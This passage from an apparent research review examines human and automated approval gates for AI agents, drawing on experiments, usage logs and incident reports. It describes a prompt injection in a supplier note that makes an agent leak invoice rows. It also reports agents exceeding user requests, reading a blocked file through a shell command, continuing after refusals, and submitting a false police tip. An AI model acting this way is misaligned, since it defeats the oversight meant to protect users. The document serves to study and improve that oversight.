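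A trial on drafted replies could make the direct comparison. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error and clinicians catch 30% of those, so 0.7% of the replies sent still contain one. Researchers would need about 6,700 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gate that halves this rate, and more if clinicians differ widely in how carefully they read. Finding enough messages would be easy, since Chen and colleagues extracted nearly 147,000 usable exchanges from three months at Stanford. It would be harder to judge more than 13,000 replies, and to do so much more reliably than the physicians who missed most of the planted errors.

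## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is the closest experimental test so far of a consequence gate for AI agents. In the experiment, 113 people supervised the same simulated agent, each under one of three arrangements.

### Eighteen actions, seven of them uninvited

The participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, spent about 11 minutes on the study. They watched an assistant work through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In one, the assistant proposed reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

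In the first arrangement, 34 people approved or denied every action. A gate based on component type would have the same effect if a hospital sent all of its agent's actions to review. In the second arrangement, which had 44 participants, a language model compared each action with the user's task, let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant.

The other 35 people used a consequence gate that they set up themselves. Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

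Some of the figures in the table follow from Yan's counts.

| Outcome | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

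After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three arrangements.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule and 31 were stopped by a "never" rule. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133 of them, so most of the overreach that ran had a participant's approval. If they had approved only 40.3%, as the people who saw every action did, the group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly the same share as those people blocked.

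### Fewer requests, but no more refusals

One argument for a consequence gate is that people will consider each request more carefully if they receive fewer. Yan's results count against this, at least for small numbers of requests. Both groups that received fewer requests approved a higher proportion of the overreach they saw. Overreach also made up a larger share of their requests, which should have made it easier to catch if the prevalence effect from visual search applied here.

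Participants spent longer on each request when there were fewer requests. They averaged about 8 seconds when every action needed approval, 9 with the rules and 12 with automated review. Some of the difference arises because the average for people who had to approve every action included quick approvals of trivial steps, such as adding a trip to a calendar. The extra time did not lead to more refusals.

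The problem is clearest with automated review. The model sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three of the 11 necessary ones, but participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

The 66.8% approval rate in the rules group is somewhat inflated. Participants who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it, so those who did were probably more permissive. But this does not explain the whole gap, because the 133 approvals amount to 54% of all the overreach in that group, even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped.

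Private information was the easiest category to settle in advance, because none of the user's tasks required access to it. Choosing "never" would have blocked two overreach actions per person and no useful work. Participants could not know that beforehand, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". The assistant read bank transactions or private messages in 36 of 70 cases.

Some participants also approved actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. In 56 cases, a participant had ruled out an action in this way but then chose "ask" for its category and received a request for it. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered sensibly once they saw the details, or clicked without much thought, and we cannot tell which from Yan's data.

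### Why consequence gates survive this result

Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, including when people made decisions, how much each decision covered and who wrote the rules. A hospital would write the rules itself and would not let its reviewer postpone nearly every decision by choosing "ask". The experiment is therefore better evidence about asking users to write their own consequence gates than about gates that an organisation writes for them.

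After the first 100 submissions, Yan also added participants to the rules group without randomisation because that group was smaller than the others. This probably doesn't explain the result. Among the 94 eligible participants from the randomised phase, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). But only 16 of those 94 had used the rules.

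The study also involved few actions. Deciding on eighteen requests in a little over two minutes would hardly tire anyone, whereas most of the advantage of the hospital's consequence gate came from the reviewer tiring after 100 outputs. People who approved every action in Yan's study therefore had the benefit of seeing everything without the main drawback, fatigue.

Finally, an action can overreach without doing much harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 109 people asked, 98 approved it, and few users would mind it. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32% for people who saw every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with the rules, so the gap remains. But Yan's measure gives a $12 insurance policy the same weight as reading someone's private messages. The categories also record the kind of consequence but not its size, so a single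 rule for spending money covers both $12 and $12,000. A gate based on stakes could deliberately let the insurance through and reserve the reviewer's time for larger payments. The participants also had no real money or data at risk.

They also felt about equally in control under all three arrangements. An organisation will therefore learn little about whether its gate works by asking staff if they feel in control of an agent.

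Narrower rules might work better than Yan's four categories. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested software that offers the user a limited standing permission when the agent makes a request. For example, the user can always allow the agent to search the current project folder but no other folder. The 16 participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions. With ordinary software, which could only grant permission for a whole tool, they chose "always allow" in 13.3%.

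People may find it easier to commit to a narrow rule with a specific case in front of them than to a broad rule for the whole day. However, Li and colleagues measured which permissions people granted and how they felt about them, so it is unclear whether participants would also have stopped more wrong actions.

### Who decides what an action would do

Yan labelled the 18 actions by hand, which kept labelling errors out of the experiment. In practice, software has to assign the labels, because an agent may have access to hundreds of tools. Yan separately tested a language model that assigned labels based on each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The test set was deliberately difficult, with many ambiguous or high-stakes tools, and three people had labelled it independently.

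The model's labels exactly matched the human labels for 69 of 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions. Agreement rose to 90% under a looser standard that ignored errors in a tool's secondary labels. Secondary labels can matter, since a tool that mainly edits files may also be able to delete them.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending its low-confidence labels to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the classifier usually gave its wrong labels high confidence. Its confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools in the full set.

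The labels were also unstable. Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. Half of the difficult tools received different action labels across runs, while the clear ones always received the same labels. If a hospital reclassified its tools every month, a dangerous one could drop out of the review queue without having changed.

A 14% miss rate would reduce the benefit of the consequence gate in the larger outpatient office but might not eliminate it. If the misses were random, the gate would avert about $2,750 a day instead of $3,200. That is well above the $986 from a component-type gate with a reviewer who tires, and slightly above the $2,630 from one with a tireless reviewer. But if all the misses fell on the agent's high-stakes work, the consequence gate would avert only about $2,190 a day, less than a component-type gate with a tireless reviewer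 but still more than one with a reviewer who tires.

Yan's classifier labels each tool rather than each use of it, so an email tool gets the same label whether the agent is sending a reminder or a diagnosis. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent search for prices in a sales folder. If the permission covers the whole search tool, the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking again. Their software instead describes each use by what the agent reads, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes.

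Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which they had found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Their software flagged 278 of these. A standing permission for each tool would have flagged none. They also tried the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a model decides whether an action is risky enough to need approval. That mode flagged six of the 291. The comparison favours their software, because they counted violations by its own definition of a boundary, while the automatic mode looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what a user has authorised. In one session, though, the automatic mode let the agent delete a folder from a different project, because deleting a local file counted as routine.

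A correct description of an action does not determine whether a person should review it. Yan's three human annotators agreed closely on what the tools could do, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed less on which actions were risky, scoring only 0.52. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47).

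The simulated reviewers were deliberately given different roles, and the two sets of labels cover different material. Still, the contrast suggests that an organisation should separate the question of what an action would do from the question of whether it justifies an interruption. Software or annotators can record that an action would delete a file or send money abroad, while a named manager decides how large a loss justifies an interruption. Otherwise the labels depend on the manager's tolerance for risk without stating it, so nobody can check it.

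### Permitted steps, forbidden result

The gates so far have judged each action separately, but a series of acceptable actions can still produce an unacceptable result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv.

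| Step | What a gate sees if it judges the step alone | What the step adds to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoices and the supplier's note | It needs both for the task, and reading changes nothing | The agent now holds confidential rows and follows a stranger's instructions |
| The agent writes report.csv | Anyone can delete a local file | The file contains the confidential rows |
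| The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor | The user has approved this recipient, and the file name is ordinary | The auditor receives what the user said not to send |

A consequence gate might still hold the last step for review because it is irreversible. But the reviewer would probably approve it, because they would see an ordinary attachment going to the right person, and the relevant fact is two steps earlier.

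The same problem can occur without an attacker. If the hospital reviews only refunds above $500, its agent could pay out $5,000 in ten refunds of $500 without human review. To catch this, the gate would need to keep a running total for each recipient.

The equivalent of a running total for information is a record of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that bases this record on the agent's operations rather than the agent's account of them. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, so when the agent asks to send report.csv, the monitor can trace the file back to the invoice rows and compare that source with the user's instruction.

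The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that could be recognised only by connecting several steps. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. They also let it block actions automatically while two AI agents each faced 120 simulated attacks. Attacks that caused an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

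These results depend on complete records, which a hospital with software from many suppliers may not have. When the researchers removed some of the records and had the monitor block everything it could not trace, one agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues' software also tracks sensitive data from step to step, even if the agent compresses a file before emailing it. In tests on partly synthetic sequences of actions, when all the tools came from one service, it stopped 86% of the sequences that broke a limit set by the user, but only 74% when the tools came from several.

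### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when an approval request shows how the earlier steps led to it. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four versions of the request. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The third and fourth versions contained the same facts, but the fourth combined them in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

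| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

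Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ordinary request left out the user's instruction, so part of the gain may have come from telling reviewers what the user had forbidden.

The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the statement or the log, possibly because a single sentence cannot explain a long chain of steps.

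Better information also takes longer to read. At these median speeds, a reviewer could handle about 37 requests with the short description in ten minutes and stop about 8 unsafe ones. If the requests also stated the consequence, the reviewer could handle 18 and stop 7. The short description does slightly better if the reviewer can't finish the queue in a day and all the requests matter equally. The fuller version is better when a gate has already reduced the queue to a few high-stakes actions that the reviewer has time to read properly.

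Refusals of sound requests would matter more outside the experiment, where violations are rarer. If 3% of requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then out of 100 requests shown with the statement of consequence, they would stop about two unsafe ones and refuse about 14 sound ones. The prevalence effect would probably lower both numbers.

### Confident and wrong

People who know they are supposed to check an agent's work may still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, and on two it failed an automatic check that pointed out the problem. On the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the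 check covered only basic functions.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures but missed 43 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A hospital therefore can't rely on its reviewer to say when they need help. Time spent was a better sign than confidence, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners caught 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

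Seeing an error may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them the results of their earlier work. Practice could explain some of that improvement, but the result is still a reason to tell reviewers which errors they missed.

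With a consequence gate, reviewers know that an output matters but not where to look. The visible failures in this study made both clear, and people caught them. A hospital could better direct reviewers' attention by attaching specific checks to each high-stakes action.

### When to stop a long task

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, so designers of an approval gate also have to decide when to interrupt it. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the agent completes a ten-step task without error only about 35% of the time. If a reviewer checks only at the end, every step after the first mistake has to be redone, but checking every step can take as long as doing the work by hand.

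Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when users should check an agent's work to minimise the total expected time. Their model uses the chance that each step is right and the time people need to confirm the work, find an error and have the agent redo the faulty part. They tested it with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

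In this model, a mistake loses only time, and redoing the work always fixes it. That is reasonable for a draft or a shopping cart, but not for a completed payment or a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. This would work like a combined gate, in which the agent's error rate determines the routine checks and the consequences of an action determine the mandatory ones.

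Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to where checks were needed. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few interruptions, but it had the highest error rate of any task, with 12.5% of steps going wrong. The researchers had based these rates on trial runs with real agents. People seem to judge how much a task matters more easily than how often an agent fails at it, so deciding where to require approval takes measured error rates as well as opinions about the stakes.

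### The missing test of source

In each of these experiments, a participant saw actions proposed by only one agent. No controlled study from 2026 appears to have mixed the work of several systems and sent it to review based on which system produced it.

Software practitioners report considering both the source of a request and its consequences. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 57.0% said they are more likely to grant a request when they trust the tool or its vendor. In addition, 67.3% said they are less likely to approve an action that does not fit the task they gave the agent, a criterion that neither source-based nor consequence-based gates include. The overreach actions in Yan's study did not fit the assigned task, yet people approved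 many of them, though Yan's participants were not software professionals.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether being told who wrote a comment changes how people judge it. In the experiment, 505 people rated the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Everyone saw the same comments, but the researchers randomly varied the authorship label. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 with the label "written by human", 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label.

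Compared with no label, the human label therefore made people much more lenient, while the AI label did not make them stricter. If the same held for office work, telling reviewers that a billing correction came from the clerk could harm their review more than telling them that an email came from the agent would help it. However, judging an argument under a news story is a different task from approving a refund, and the study had no queue and no limit on reviewers' time.

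*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the eye-tracking experiment on labelled code that Salerno and colleagues summarise. People wrote all the code, so any difference came from the label alone. The 32 participants looked at labelled code up to 60% longer when it was complex. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether anyone found them.

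Marking some sources for review may also affect how much people trust the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items led people to find unmarked items more credible, even after the researchers explained how they applied the warnings. Under a component-type gate, doctors who know that a person checks the agent's emails might similarly trust the rule engine's output more because it carries no warning, although nobody has checked it.

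## Records of human review in deployed agents and AI-written code

Companies that run or sell agents keep logs of what the agents do and what people approve. These logs cover ordinary work and far more actions than any experiment, but nobody has checked most of those actions for errors. The logs are therefore better evidence of how much work a review gate would create than of how many mistakes it would stop.

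### How many actions are irreversible

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. The agents belonged to Anthropic's customers and ran on its language model, Claude, which also assigned the labels in the analysis.

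Claude labelled 0.8% of the calls irreversible, for instance emails to customers. A rule requiring human review only for irreversible calls would select roughly 8,000 calls from the whole sample. A person appeared to take some part in 73% of the calls, though possibly only by giving the agent instructions.

In practice, a gate would send more than one call in 125 to review, because irreversible calls are rare and even a low false-alarm rate would add many reversible ones. With the error rates of Yan's classifier (14% misses and 4% false alarms), it would select about 47 of every 1,000 calls, and only about 7 of those would be irreversible. Yan chose difficult tools, so ordinary calls would probably produce fewer false alarms. Labelling errors could also have inflated the 0.8% figure. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.4% of the reversible calls, about half of the calls it counted as irreversible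 were actually reversible.

The figure also depends on the kind of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and an agent that edits the same file 50 times adds 50 reversible calls to the total. In the outpatient office, requiring review of irreversible actions would send two thirds of the agent's work to reviewers, all of it emails. An organisation has to count its own irreversible actions to know whether its reviewers could keep up.

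Anthropic analysed each call in isolation, so the count excludes harm that builds up over several steps. It covers only one provider's models, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They also could not tell real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security evaluations. The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the logs, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, but some customers may have reviewed their agents' work later, outside the logs.

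People appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If complex tasks also have higher stakes, this pattern is the reverse of what allocating review by consequence would produce, but the analysis did not compare human involvement with stakes.

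Records from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, fit the explanation about experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Interrupting also works only if the damage can still be stopped or undone, which is more likely with unfinished code than with a sent email.

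### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which another person reviews before it becomes part of the project. Agents now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in open-source projects. They ordered 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

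| Outcome | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict, so the approval rate is not the share of code that projects accepted. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews also gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

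The reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In January 2025, the approval rate in these projects was 37.8% for human-written pull requests and 30.7% for those from agents. By June, the rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' was 10 points higher. These figures compare reviewers as a group because too few individuals had reviewed enough pull requests of both kinds in both periods.

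Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated, looking less closely after many uneventful approvals. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. But equally careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality.

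The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval, while the calendar date added little. This counts against a general improvement in the agents, which should have made the date matter more. Reviewers may, however, have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would also improve the code they saw. The changes did not become smaller over the period, so easier reviewing probably does not explain the pattern.

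Workload is another possible cause. The median time between submitting a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, a congested team checks less even if nobody is tired or careless.

If the outpatient office's agent has improved, the hospital should review fewer of its emails, but if the reviewer has stopped reading closely, the hospital should shorten the queue or rotate the work, as Yu and colleagues recommend. The approval rate rises in both cases, so the hospital would need to plant known errors to tell which had happened. Either way, each review prevents less harm than it did at the start, and a component-type gate that never changes will keep requiring the same amount of review time.

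### Permission prompts at work

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have overstated their care, so the true share who read requests carefully could be lower.

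The survey also suggests that people informally base permissions on an action's possible consequences. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant permission just to read files, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete them. Many also had absolute limits, such as never granting access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the computer (56.1%). But time pressure can weaken these limits. One interviewee described skipping the reading when work was due in three hours.

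Human review looks less careful in logs than in self-reports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. As with hospital override rates, the percentage alone does not show that people were careless, since most commands are harmless. In the same product, however, users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans. They may consider plans more carefully because plans come up less often than commands and affect the whole task. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

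A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. The number of approvals in these users' logs is a poor measure of oversight, because the most consequential commands may never have produced a prompt.

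*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

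These reports are useful for understanding why approval fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because people write about disasters and not about the prompts that prevented them. A prompt usually shows the command but not its effect, so reading it carefully may not help much. An agent may also have other ways to get the result a reviewer refused. When software stopped agents from reading a file with the built-in tool, some read it with an ordinary shell command instead. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

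### Replacing the person with an automated reviewer

Three developers have responded by delegating most approvals to another AI model. Their systems resemble consequence gates, because the model screens for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no approval, since version control (software that keeps earlier copies) makes the edits easy to undo. A classifier checks most other actions.

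OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 were such requests and would previously have interrupted someone. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

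Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They instructed it to be more lenient when the stakes are low, and it can open files to see what a command would do. During development, some cases passed in six runs out of ten, which usually meant the policy was too vague. A hospital could use the same repeated test on its own stakes labels.

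| Agent | Actions the automated reviewer checks | Share it blocks | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions other than reading files and editing them within the project | 0.4% of harmless actions in a test | When the agent asks, or after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex | Actions outside the sandbox, 7.2% of the total in OpenAI's sample | 1% | 3 times in 10,000 actions in the sample |
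| Cursor | Actions that no existing permission or sandbox covers | About 4% | At least once in about 7% of chats |

These figures show a large reduction in interruptions, but a reviewer that approved everything would reduce them even more, so the more important measure is how many harmful actions get through. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases of the same kind.

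In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Classifying an action correctly therefore depends on what the user agreed to as well as on the consequences, because a deletion that one user asked for could be a disaster for another.

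Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how well human reviewers do. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. Records of real use also favor the classifier, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone could produce the gap.

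All three companies sell the agents whose interruptions they want to reduce, and their measures of safety come mostly from tests they designed or commissioned. Even so, Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Under this arrangement, a model reviews most actions and a person reviews the few with the most at stake. That helps only if the person checks them well, and Yan's participants approved 46% of the overreach that an automated reviewer sent them.

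### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon required sign-off for AI-assisted code, which the company denies. Amazon's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone removed the phrase before the meeting.

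Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause unrelated to AI and blamed systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed this incident, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have caught it only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. The label also depends on who assigns it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes multiple outages to AI-assisted code. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who used such entries to estimate how often AI-assisted code fails would get a very different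 answer from one who used Amazon's account.

Press reports based on internal documents also described a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon. According to NDTV, it covered 335 systems in the company's top tier of importance, and engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes these systems as directly affecting customers, including ordering and payments. The reset therefore selected systems by importance. If it applied to every change in those systems, it is compatible with Amazon's denial, because changes made without AI would also have needed two reviews.

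This rule is a coarse consequence gate. A corrected spelling mistake in the payment system would need two reviews, while a dangerous change to a minor system that payments depend on might need fewer. But an organisation can apply such a rule without knowing who or what wrote the code. The reports are evidence of what Amazon's managers chose under pressure, but not of how many errors the second reviewer caught. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presented a revised job guideline for the company's engineers. The guideline also puts the outcome ahead of the choice of tools, though it is not a rule about review.

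### Work with more than one author

The outpatient office's logs do not reliably show whether a person or an AI produced an output, because they record which account submitted it. If the clerk asks a chatbot to write a billing correction and pastes in the answer, the log will attribute the correction to the clerk, and a gate that reviews only AI output will let it pass.

The same problem affects research on AI-written code. Yu and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with 6,618 that they classed as human-authored, but people can submit code that an AI tool wrote. If many did, both groups contained AI-written code and differed mainly in whether an agent or a person submitted it. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that projects merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster and with fewer comments than those by people alone. In such studies, researchers can identify AI help only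 where it leaves a visible sign.

Some open-source projects rely on contributors to disclose their use of AI. Fedora, a Linux operating system, adopted a policy in October 2025 that requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. A contributor who rewrites the tool's suggestion, or who follows its advice as Amazon's engineer did, may have nothing to disclose. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, had gone further in June 2025 and decided to decline contributions believed to include AI-generated content. The word "believed" is sensible because maintainers often cannot prove where code came from.

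A source rule can also make its labels less reliable. If disclosing AI use means waiting for a senior engineer's review, people who are short of time have a reason not to disclose it, and careless people may be the most likely to hide it. Reviewers would then spend their time on the work of the most honest contributors. The hospital can avoid this problem for its own agent by labeling the outputs automatically, but it can't do the same for staff who use other tools. And if nearly everyone uses AI for some of their work, a rule that covers all AI-assisted output will send almost everything to review.

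### Actions that only looked harmless

Consequence rules have a similar weakness, because someone has to predict what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking command that builds a program. If the project depends on malicious code, the build can run a hidden script that reads the user's private login key. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory.

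Agents also misjudge what they are acting on. Anthropic's records include agents that mistook a shared resource for one reserved for testing. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A review gate that relied on the agent's own description of these actions would have treated them as safer than they were.

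In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of such actions minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Agents routinely fill in web forms, and a review gate that treated forms as low-risk, or was designed on the assumption that nothing in a test could reach the outside world, would have let the tip through.

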